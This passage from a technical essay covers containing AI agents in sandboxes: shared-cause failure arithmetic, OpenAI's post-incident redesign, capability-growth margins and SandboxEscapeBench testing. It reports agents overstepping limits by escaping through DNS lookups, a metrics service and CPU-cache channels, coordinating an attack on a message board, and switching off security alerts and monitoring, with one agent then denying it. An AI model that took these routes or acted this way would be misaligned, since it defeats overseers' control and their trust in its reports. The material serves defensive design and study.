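Sandbox designers have no failure records from which to estimate these figures, so they should not take the once-in-500-years result seriously. But they can apply the three conditions without data, and in this example doing so eliminated three of the five layers before any calculation.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

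A common-cause failure is one cause that defeats several barriers at once. If two layers each fail 1 time in 100 and are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Engineers often use the beta-factor model, which the reliability engineer Karl Fleming introduced in 1975, to correct this figure. Let *p* be the chance that a layer fails, and β the share of its failures whose cause also defeats the other layer. The chance that both fail is then approximately

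β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]².

With *p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. When one failure in ten has a shared cause, both barriers are about eleven times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent.

The shared cause also removes most of the benefit of adding layers. Three independent layers would all fail together one time in a million. But if the shared cause defeats the third layer too, the chance is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 1 in 999, hardly better than with two. Reducing β from 10% to 1% would help much more, since even two layers would then fail together only about 1 time in 5,050. Finding and removing one shared password may therefore reduce the risk more than adding another layer.

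A sandbox's β depends partly on the agent inside it. Suppose that 1 run in 100 is skilled and persistent enough to defeat any layer, and that the other 99 never try. Two layers would then each fail in 1 run in 100, and always in the same runs, even if they had no hardware, software or staff in common. In this extreme case β is 100%, because the agent is the shared cause of every failure.

### What the barriers of a sandbox share

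Containers on one machine share its kernel. Virtual machines each have their own kernel, but those on the same server share its processor, and OpenAI's testers later found that agents in two such machines could exchange messages through the processor's cache. Less obviously, products from different suppliers often include the same code. The same testing found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Indian Express lists Node.js, Bun and Envoy among the programs the flaw affected. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time. A developer who ran agents' code in Node.js and filtered their traffic with Envoy would have had the same flaw in both layers.

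Layers that share no code can still fail together if they share a credential or an administrator. OpenAI's shared login for the package server gave many supposedly separate runs access to the same storage. The tokens that agents collected on 19 July created a similar link at the level of cloud permissions, where an administrator can change many barriers without breaking through any of them. A contractor can also spread one fault across several companies, as Irregular did through its test environments.

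The layers also have the model in common, and its dispositions are probably the hardest shared cause of failure to remove. A model as persistent as the long-running one OpenAI described puts pressure on every barrier at once. If the developer also relies on the model to follow a prompt, monitor another copy of itself and help maintain the code, one bad tendency can weaken all three safeguards.

In early October, two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming work weakened the company's monitoring, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. One, a GPT-6.1 Sol agent, switched off alerts to the security team. The other, a GPT-6 Astra agent, removed its monitoring module and then denied it. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. They could reach the monitoring through their assigned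 work, so neither needed to escape from anything.

Copies of one model do not all behave alike, though. During the July attack, some agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and left. One agent hesitated over attacking a real company, then carried on when another posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. These differences in caution should have helped, but agents who posted on the board could talk others out of being cautious. Preventing runs from communicating therefore also helps keep their failures independent.

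### Do safeguards fail together in practice?

Software engineers have known for decades that people working separately make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran a million test cases on 27 versions of one program, each written separately to the same specification. Most versions failed very rarely, but at least two failed in 1,255 of the cases, far more often than if the versions had failed independently. Some inputs were hard enough that different programmers got them wrong.

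Language models seem to have the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that erred at random on a question with four options would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study used exam-style questions and a job-application screening task, so it does not show that two models would miss the same attack. But it is a good reason not to assume that a monitor from another developer is independent.

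A monitor may also fail on purpose. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) considers using one copy of an untrusted model to check another copy's work, and notes that the two might collude. It suggests mixing in work that the developer knows to be bad, so that the developer can catch a monitor that lets everything pass. This turns the condition that a layer be auditable into a routine check, although it helps less if the monitor can tell the planted work from real work.

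The clearest experiment on stacked safeguards concerns misuse by people. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a system in which one classifier checks the user's request, a model answers it, and another classifier checks the answer. Their initial attacks succeeded 0% of the time on a set of dangerous requests. When they found a way past each component in turn and combined these methods, 71% of attacks succeeded. The method assumes that the attacker can tell which component blocked a request. In a sandbox, an informative error message gives an agent the same help, so it is safer for all layers to refuse in the same way and send their explanations only to the logs.

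Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making models safe in the first place. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions under which each might fail. If all the techniques failed under the same conditions, combining them would add no protection. The comparison rests on arguments about each technique rather than observed failures, so it can suggest where to look for a shared cause but cannot provide a value for β.

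### OpenAI's redesign

Since July, OpenAI has been rebuilding its research environment to reduce the risk that a single cause defeats several barriers at once. Its first measures, on 20 July, were crude. It required a micro virtual machine for every workload in its research container service, at first blocked all outbound access from those workloads, and soon removed the package server from the service. It also paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

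The permanent design, which OpenAI described in stages between August and November, has four main parts.

| Change | Failure it answers | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| A stored copy of the web replaces the live internet | Agents attack outside systems or look up answers | Pages do not change, and the copy may lack something a task needs |
| Containers run inside light virtual machines | One kernel flaw exposes a whole host | Engineers have to move and test each workload |
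| The sandbox and the cluster each enforce their own network limits | One exception or mistake opens the way out | A new connection needs permission in two places |
| Engineers remove, restrict or replace supporting services | A service stores messages or relays requests | Software that was easy to install needs another source |

Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an account on a Chinese business site, explains that the container limits which files and programs the agent's code can touch. The virtual machine around it has its own kernel, so code that escapes the container still does not control the physical server. Firewalls and permission controls surround the server. Unlike the layers in July, the outer ones are meant to contain an agent that has already taken over something inside. OpenAI also added controls to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its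 own network boundary, which addresses what agents did with the load balancers.

Two network layers are independent only if no single mistake can open both. In August OpenAI was already introducing separate limits at the sandbox and the cluster. On 20 September an agent in training still got out through name lookups, which the sandbox did not filter and nothing further out stopped. A second layer adds no protection against a route that both layers leave open. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved domains and record types.

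The same episode exposed a drawback of the offline web. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, and its search tool returned nothing useful. It tried to reach real search engines, failed, and then found the name-lookup service. An offline copy of the web removes one way out of the sandbox, but when it lacks a page a task needs, the agent has a reason to look for another way out. The developer can reduce this problem by solving each task inside the copy before giving it to a model, though this adds work to every task.

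Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". This is stricter than its August policy, which let some research workloads fetch live pages with special permission. The change is awkward for a company whose recent products browse websites and use apps for customers, because its models now have to learn these skills on stored pages. OpenAI intends to keep the policy until better safeguards justify wider access, but hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

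The delays are easier to see than the loss in quality. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August and stopped frontier training again for eleven days in September. In mid-August, many workloads for its Astra models were still waiting to move to the new environments. Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. OpenAI has not published a comparison of models trained with and without live web access, so nobody outside the company can tell how much skill models lose by training on the offline web.

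"Offline" also needs qualification, because the models have no permitted route to the internet but the machines around them are still connected to other machines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes network and cloud perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". But according to Diario TI, OpenAI acknowledged in October that the system was not completely separate from outside networks, because running and monitoring experiments requires some connections. Clubic notes that researchers still control their experiments remotely.

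### Lowering the load

A barrier deals with an agent that is trying to get out, whereas the first of the nuclear levels is meant to prevent the attempt. OpenAI's experiments with prompts suggest that prevention could help considerably, since a product's system prompt and harness cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than a hundred. The prompt for OpenAI's coding product, for instance, encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

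In the chemical engineers' terms, adding the prompt reduces how often the starting event happens, and it takes less effort than any other change in this section. If agents took over the proxy twice a year without the prompt and a hundredth as often with it, the 2 at the start of the calculation would become 0.02.

Even if the prompt cuts escape attempts a hundredfold, the chance of an incident may fall by less. Suppose that in 10,000 runs, 1,000 agents try to get out, each with a 1% chance of success. At least one will almost certainly succeed. If the prompt cuts the number that try to 10, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, which is only a tenfold reduction.

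The hundredfold figure is also open to doubt. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the tendency "can" drop this far, which may describe the best result rather than the average. It designed the test after the incident and measured only one kind of task. Its technical report attributes the result to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another, so it is unclear which was used. The figure also does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the surrounding software, so a developer cannot tell from it which one to copy.

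The prompt can also make tests of hacking skill less accurate, because a more cautious model may hide some of its ability. A developer could run most tests with the prompt and a smaller number without it in a stronger sandbox. The prompt is harder to rely on in training, where rewards for out-of-bounds behaviour can gradually teach the model to ignore it. Reducing the load on the barriers is worthwhile, but a designer should not weaken a barrier because of it.

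### Can sandboxing be enough on its own?

After the year's incidents, many people asked why developers did not simply build better sandboxes. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up the question at the end of September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He describes himself as mostly refereeing other people's arguments, and the history he recounts contains evidence for both sides.

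Critics of the developers can argue that the incidents are very weak evidence about the limits of sandboxing, because the developers were careless and nobody had used a good sandbox. Green faults OpenAI for rebuilding the package server in early July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. The shared credential, the firewall exception and Irregular's open connection were also ordinary mistakes with standard fixes.

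But Green also notes that agents kept getting out after OpenAI had tightened its controls. An anonymous security engineer at the company said in September that sandboxing is harder than it sounds but tractable. *Managing frontier AI risk* goes further and says the July incident showed why OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. OpenAI has some interest in this conclusion, since it makes the incident look less like a maintenance failure, but its later tests provide stronger evidence for it. Even against the hardened design, its agents found unknown vulnerabilities and ways out of virtual machines. OpenAI's statement about these tests, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), covers the sandbox and the monitoring together. It says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors.

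Complete disconnection might solve the problem, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping would mean stationing research teams at data centres around the world. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he doubts whether the extra security would be worth it. Developers have still taken partial steps towards disconnection. Anthropic cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations about two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, according to Clubic.

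As the critics argue, a separate credential for each run, a patched kernel and a package server that could not reach the internet would very likely have stopped the July attack. But a well-built sandbox may still fail to contain the next model, because the people who build it cannot know in advance which of their assumptions is wrong.

A better reason not to depend on the sandbox is that developers eventually give the model access beyond it. OpenAI relies most on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. As employees and then customers give the model wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended, and on controls built into the product. A sandbox can give the developer time to test whether those safeguards work, but it cannot replace them, because a useful assistant needs access to the files and websites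 that the sandbox blocks.

### When another layer makes things worse

The sociologist Charles Perrow objected to the strategy of adding safeguards. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Serious accidents are then a normal result of how the system is built. A new safety device adds parts and connections, so it can cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. One of his examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where designers added zirconium plates late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966 a piece came loose and blocked coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

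Monitoring has also given agents ways out of sandboxes. When OpenAI reduced the connections out of its training environment, it kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Its red-teaming agents then found flaws in "almost every one of these services", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, that gave them limited internet access. Huxiu reports that in one case agents got the metrics service to fetch outside addresses for them. The package server had failed in much the same way, but the metrics service was itself part of the monitoring.

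Staff can also become less careful when they know other layers exist. Scott Sagan warns in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that each guard may leave the work to the others, and that organisations may respond to extra protection by taking more risk. AI developers deliberately take a similar risk when they trust the sandbox enough to switch off a model's other safeguards for a test.

Adding a layer can still be worthwhile despite this objection. Suppose the combined chance of escape through a sandbox's existing routes is 0.001, and a new layer would cut it to 0.0001 but open a route of its own. The layer is still worth having if the chance of escape by the new route is below 0.0009. Perrow argues that designers tend to calculate how much a layer reduces the existing risk and assume that it adds no new risk.

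Some of OpenAI's changes avoid the problem by removing something. Without the package server, agents lost a message board and a relay, and engineers had one less complicated program to understand. A pause that starts automatically after an alarm loosens the coupling because it gives people time to think. If a layer needs a new connection, as a monitor does to send out its records, the designer can use a device that physically carries data in only one direction. That would stop an agent from getting answers back from the internet, though the agent could still send data out with the records.

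## Setting margins against growing capability

A sandbox that contains today's model will eventually have to contain a more capable one. The developer needs to know how much more capable a model can be before the sandbox fails, and how soon such a model will arrive. Engineers usually express a structure's spare strength as a safety factor, its capacity divided by the expected load. If a post can carry 10 tonnes and the designer expects a load of 5 tonnes, the safety factor is 2.

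### Why a safety factor is not enough

The calculation uses one number for capacity and one for load, although both vary. Suppose capacity averages 10 and load averages 5, and they vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Capacity minus load then averages 5, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. The post fails when this difference drops below zero, which is more than about 3.5 standard deviations below its average and happens about 2 times in 10,000.

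If the load is less predictable, with a standard deviation of 3, the safety factor is still 2, but the standard deviation of the gap rises to √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.16. A failure now occurs when the gap falls just 1.6 standard deviations below its average, which happens about 6 times in 100. To get back to 2 failures in 10,000, the designer would have to raise the average capacity to about 16, for a safety factor of more than 3.

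The load on a sandbox is more like the second case. Most agents never test its walls, but an agent given an impossible task may test them for hours. The load distribution probably has a longer tail than a normal distribution, so even 6 in 100 could be too low for a sandbox with a nominal safety factor of 2.

The chance of failure also rises much faster than the safety factor falls. In the first example, if the average load grows from 5 to 7, the safety factor drops from 2 to about 1.4, and the chance of failure rises from 2 in 10,000 to about 170 in 10,000.

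### A vessel that leaked before it burst

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories measured the margin of a nuclear containment building by pressurising a quarter-scale model until it failed. The model was based on the building around a reactor at Ohi in Japan. It had concrete walls, steel cables called tendons that held the concrete in compression, and a steel lining 1.6 millimetres thick to keep gas in. Its design pressure was 0.39 megapascals, roughly four times normal air pressure.

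*Overpressurization Test of a 1:4-Scale Prestressed Concrete Containment Vessel Model* (Hessheimer, Klamerus and colleagues, 2003) describes how the team slowly filled the model with nitrogen in September 2000. They first detected a leak at 2.5 times the design pressure, when the model was losing about 1.5% of its gas a day. At 3.3 times, the rate was nearly 1,000% a day, and the test ended because the pumps could not keep up. The lining had torn in 26 places, but the rest of the structure had suffered little damage.

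To find out when the structure itself would break, the engineers sealed the inside with a rubbery membrane, filled the model almost to the top with water and raised the pressure again in November 2001. *Functional and Structural Failure Mode Overpressurization Tests* (Hessheimer, Shibata and Costello, 2003) reports that the sensors detected the first snapped tendon wire soon after the pressure passed its earlier peak. Over the next six minutes or so, they recorded 57 probable wire breaks, increasingly close together. The model burst at 3.63 times the design pressure.

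The model therefore had a safety factor of about 2.5 against leaking and 3.6 against bursting. The lower figure matters more for a building meant to keep radioactive gas in. A sandbox also has several margins, because an agent may be able to send out a stolen password long before it can take over the host machine. The developer should estimate a margin for each property the sandbox has to preserve, and quote the smallest.

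The leak was useful because it gave a warning well before the rupture and let out gas so quickly that the team could not reach the bursting pressure until they had plugged it.

Software barriers rarely fail this gradually. A container with an undiscovered flaw doesn't weaken until an agent finds the flaw, after which it may offer no resistance at all. This is a cliff-edge effect, like the one at Fukushima, and strengthening other parts of the sandbox does little to prevent it. Suppose a sandbox has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that any agent could exploit, and otherwise fails 2 times in 10,000, as in the first example. The total chance of failure is about 1.02%, and doubling the sandbox's capacity would reduce it only to 1%.

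A leak does not relieve the pressure in a sandbox either. The notes that agents left on OpenAI's package server increased the load on every other barrier. But they also served as a warning, since they began about two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

A sandbox's capacity can also drop while the model inside stays the same. When someone publishes a kernel flaw, an agent no longer needs the skill to discover it, only to exploit it, so the margin is smaller until the developer installs the patch.

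### Turning a margin into months

A margin against wind can last for decades because the wind changes little. AI capability grows quickly, so it is more useful to express a sandbox's margin as a length of time. If the load doubles every *d* months and the sandbox can withstand *m* times the present load, then

months of cover = *d* × log₂ *m*.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates *d* in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It measures a model by the length of the hacking tasks the model can complete, defined as the time a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a fourfold margin lasts 4.7 × log₂ 4 = 9.4 months.

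| Doubling time | Twofold margin | Fourfold margin | Sixteenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 18.8 months |
| 4 months (AISI's reading of METR's software tasks) | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

If the load that AI capability places on a sandbox doubles every 4.7 months, doubling the sandbox's margin extends its protection by only 4.7 months. A developer who wanted two years of protection would need a sandbox that could withstand about 34 times the present load.

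A margin also runs out sooner if capability grows faster than expected. A developer with a fourfold margin in November 2025 would have expected it to last until about March 2027. On the February estimate, it would have run out around the end of August 2026, with no change to the sandbox. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The February estimate rests on few models, but leaving out any one of the earlier models keeps the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

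The latest result suggests that growth has not slowed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only a few months before GPT-6 Astra, never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as finding "no evidence" that the acceleration will slow. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and models solved it the first time it was used. At 4.7 months per doubling, capability would have slightly more than doubled in that time.

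The test measured how well models break into a network rather than escape a sandbox, and the conditions favoured them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that nobody was defending the network, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. Still, the scores went from complete failure to complete success between two models, so a developer who relied on Sol's failures as proof of a margin would have had no warning.

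These figures can also make a sandbox look safer than it is, because AISI counts a task as within a model's reach when the model succeeds 80% of the time. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed that often on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Suppose an expert needs 64 minutes to escape a certain sandbox. The margin over Sonnet 4.5 looks fourfold, and the formula gives 9.4 months of protection. But by then, a new model would escape in four of every five attempts. A developer running 100,000 evaluations has to worry much earlier, when the chance of escape per attempt is one in a million.

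The developer could therefore set a reserve, a margin *r* below which the sandbox must never fall. The margin then lasts for *d* × log₂(*m* ÷ *r*). With a reserve of 2, a fourfold margin lasts 4.7 months instead of 9.4, and with a reserve of 4, no time is left. To choose *r* properly, the developer would need to know how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. AISI cannot measure this for the newest models because they almost always complete its longest task, which takes an expert 12 hours.

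### What wears a margin away unnoticed

The formula starts from the present load, which is easy to underestimate. A test shows what a model did with the tools, instructions and time it had, and the model may do much better with different tools or instructions, or more time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out a model's full ability.

AISI limits each task in its trend measurements to 2.5 million tokens and gives the model only simple supporting software so that results stay comparable over time. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. Without the token limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. In its simulated networks, AISI has allowed up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according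 to Help Net Security. That token count is 29 times the limit behind the 4.7-month figure.

AISI also finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets, so the gap between measured and actual ability is probably growing with each generation. The true doubling time may therefore be shorter than the measured one.

Better tools have a similar effect. A developer might test a sandbox in March and give its agents a better debugger in April without treating this as a change in load. Further training between tests is harder to notice because the model may keep its name. AISI published results for an early version of Mythos Preview before a later version became the first model to complete a simulated network called Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

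These effects multiply. In a hypothetical case, a developer believes it has a fourfold margin, but its test brought out only two-thirds of the model's ability, better tools have since added 30%, and longer runs have added 50%. The load is now 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.5 ≈ 2.9 times what the developer assumed, and the remaining margin is about 1.4. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, that margin lasts about two months instead of 9.4, before subtracting any reserve.

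### Margins in the EU Code and company policies

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. Signatories must decide whether each serious risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The Code's examples of these include capability improvements after an assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full capabilities, and safeguards that someone circumvents or switches off.

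This covers most of the ways a margin can shrink, but it sets no minimum size. Signatories must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their justification "would no longer hold". They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, or if the model changes materially through further training, new tools or more computing power per run. They must also update the reports for their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions. At AISI's February rate, capability grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a margin smaller than that could run out between two scheduled reports.

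The Code is less helpful for sandboxes because it requires the full assessment only before a model goes on the market or after a material change. Signatories run lighter tests throughout development, but the demands on a sandbox are often greatest before the full assessment, while the developer is still training the model and testing it with its safeguards off.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also the company's public summary under the Code, commits it to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a remaining risk. For example, if OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. OpenAI also treats a single round of elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". Both rules are sensible, but neither specifies how much stronger than the model a sandbox should be. The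 framework's levels for loss of control, the risk closest to a sandbox escape, "remain exploratory" except where they concern AI that improves itself.

Other companies' policies also contained few numbers at the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine set capability thresholds and seven committed to eliciting a model's full capabilities. Most described their thresholds in words, although xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that METR compared.

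Some earlier policies gave figures for when to retest models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Both companies planned a buffer to give warning before a model became dangerous. They have since rewritten these policies, and the figures are no longer current commitments. The figures were also based on effective compute, which is easier to measure than a model's ability to defeat a sandbox.

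### Does capability have a unit?

A sceptic could object that this approach borrows a calculation that doesn't apply. A safety factor divides one quantity by another, so both need the same unit. The Sandia engineers could measure both in megapascals, but there is no unit for skill at escaping sandboxes, so "a fourfold margin" may not mean anything.

Task length is the best candidate for measuring the load a model puts on a sandbox, but it is rough. AISI warns that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. It timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Even if the timing were perfect, a model that can handle tasks twice as long wouldn't necessarily put twice the load on a sandbox. The load might not increase at all if the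 sandbox has no flaws, and might increase far more if its only flaw takes an expert nine hours to find.

The Sandia tests suggest that the missing unit is only part of the difficulty. The engineers could measure pressure very precisely, but the metallurgical examination showed that fabrication defects had contributed to nearly all the tears in the lining. Hessheimer and colleagues warn readers not to infer the strength of real plants from the model, because the results depended so much on how it was built. The engineers learned the model's margin by raising the pressure until it failed, and a developer can also test a sandbox to failure.

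To judge whether a sandbox will contain a model, it may be enough to rank models without measuring how much better one is than another. If model B is better than model A at every relevant skill, and a sandbox has withstood a determined escape attempt by B, it will probably also withstand A under the same conditions. The argument fails if A is better than B at a skill that matters, or if A makes far more attempts than B did, such as a million compared with ten.

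Ranking leads to the practical rule of testing a sandbox with a stronger model than the one it will contain. A company can follow this rule for its older models but not for its newest, because no stronger model exists. It can instead make the newest model a stronger attacker by giving it a larger budget, better tools, a plan of the sandbox or help from a human expert. How much this adds is uncertain. According to Help Net Security, AISI expects human guidance to improve results like those on Zero Energy but did not measure by how much.

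The developer also cannot use a ranking to predict how long the sandbox will stay ahead. The simplest remedy is an expiry date, after which nobody may use the sandbox without testing it again. Setting the date needs no unit either. The developer can find the shortest time new models have taken to go from failing a comparable test to passing it reliably, and set the sandbox to expire sooner than that. After Zero Energy, a few months looks like the most anyone should allow. The approval should also lapse early if the model, its tools or its budget changes.

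*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The centre still wants companies to revisit their risk assessments, many of which date from when models were much weaker.

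The months-of-cover formula is still useful as a check on an expiry date, although the objection is right that nobody should quote a safety factor for a sandbox as they would for a steel post. The formula shows that a one-year approval would need about a sixfold margin at the February rate, with nothing held in reserve. The developer proposing it can then say whether it has any evidence for that margin. An expiry date also works only if somebody enforces it, so when a sandbox's approval expires, the runs should stop until someone has tested the sandbox against the current model.

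## Testing a sandbox up to and beyond its design limit

A sandbox test should start with quick checks that need no AI model and end with the strongest available models attacking a copy of the sandbox with some barriers already disabled. The quick checks come first because a fault that a script could find in a minute can invalidate every later result.

### The test sequence

The tester first compares the sandbox as built with its specification, checking the container's privileges, the addresses each machine can reach and any missing patches. Miner (2026), in *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, advises schools to check the actual firewall rules rather than trust a supplier's claim that a tool has no internet access. Nobody had made that check in Irregular's environments.

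The tester then confirms each invariant with a separate test. A test that always passes may be broken, so the tester should also violate the invariant on purpose and check that the test fails. Invariants about programs outside the sandbox are easy to forget. Miner describes findings by Pillar Security about four coding products, including Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. In each product, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, so a test that looks only for code leaving the sandbox would pass all four.

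The tester then raises the load one kind at a time. If the design basis allows one agent working for eight hours, the tester might try 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, then go back to eight hours and increase the number of agents. A sandbox that holds at 16 hours and fails at 32 has at least a twofold margin in duration, but it may have no margin in the number of agents. The first failure reveals only the weakest escape route, so the tester closes that route and continues, much as the Sandia engineers sealed their leaking vessel to find out when it would burst.

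After that, the tester disables one barrier at a time, because otherwise the outer barriers hardly get tested. Suppose determined agents leave the container in 5% of attempts. In 3,000 attempts, only about 150 reach the virtual machine around it. If the agents start outside the container, all 3,000 attempts test the virtual machine. Disabling two barriers at once is also useful, because barriers tend to fail together. With five barriers, there are 5 ways to disable one and 10 ways to disable two, so a tester can reasonably try them all.

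For each failure, the tester records the load, the barrier that failed, the false entry in the assumption register, and whether anyone noticed. The tester also records blocked attempts, because a thousand runs without an escape are evidence that the barriers work only if the agents tested them.

### SandboxEscapeBench

SandboxEscapeBench, which Marchand and colleagues published in March 2026, is the most systematic public test of whether models can escape a container. Each task places a container inside a virtual machine and hides a flag in the virtual machine's files. A model that reads the flag has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities and isolates the model from the real host.

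The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with one deliberate weakness taken from the public record. The prompt tells the model that it is in a container and should escape, but not what the weakness is. A security expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5, and two others rated them separately and mostly agreed to within one point. Each model made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

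| Level | What an escape requires | Tasks | First results for the best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noticing an obvious configuration mistake | 3 | High success rates |
| 2 | A well-known method and a little searching | 3 | High success rates |
| 3 | Knowledge of a specific flaw, or several steps | 7 | 40% for GPT-5 and for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 4 | Research into a complex flaw, or several phases | 2 | 0% |
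| 5 | A deep understanding of the kernel or container software | 3 | 0% |

The results for levels 1 and 2 are the most useful to a developer. A professional could do any of these tasks in less than half an hour, and the weaknesses are the kind people leave when they set up a test environment in a hurry. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat a plain container as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a restricted container inside it.

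Across all 18 tasks, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Opus 4.5 in about half (the paper gives both 49% and 56%). Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, escaped in 18%, and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This trend is an average over very different weaknesses. Attempts on a single weakness may all fail below some budget and often succeed above it, and Marchand and colleagues warn that a run of failures at a small budget does not prove that a weakness cannot be exploited. Many attempts cost only about a dollar.

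Newer models made the first results obsolete within two months. Marchand and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 with a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including those at levels 4 and 5, and succeeded in 76 of its 90 runs (about 84%). The other three succeeded in about two-thirds of theirs. The jump since Opus 4.5 is partly due to the budget, which was 40 times larger, and the paper did not separate the budget's effect from that of the newer models.

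In the long runs, unlike the short ones, models sometimes crashed the sandbox while attacking it and could then do nothing more. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended this way, so each of its long runs ended in either an escape or a crash. Crashes also accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the other three models' failures. Across the extended tests, 18 of the 75 crashes took down the virtual machine as well as the container. The benchmark counts a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would end the run and attract attention. A developer should record crashes separately, because on a shared server they could also stop other people's work.

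### What a planted weakness can show

SandboxEscapeBench includes only published flaws, so it measures how well a model recognises and uses known kinds of flaw. It leaves out zero-days by design, and it also omits flaws in the hypervisor and the processor. Nobody monitors the runs. A score of 84% is the chance of escaping from a sandbox with a known flaw, and a developer's own sandbox may have no such flaw or a worse one.

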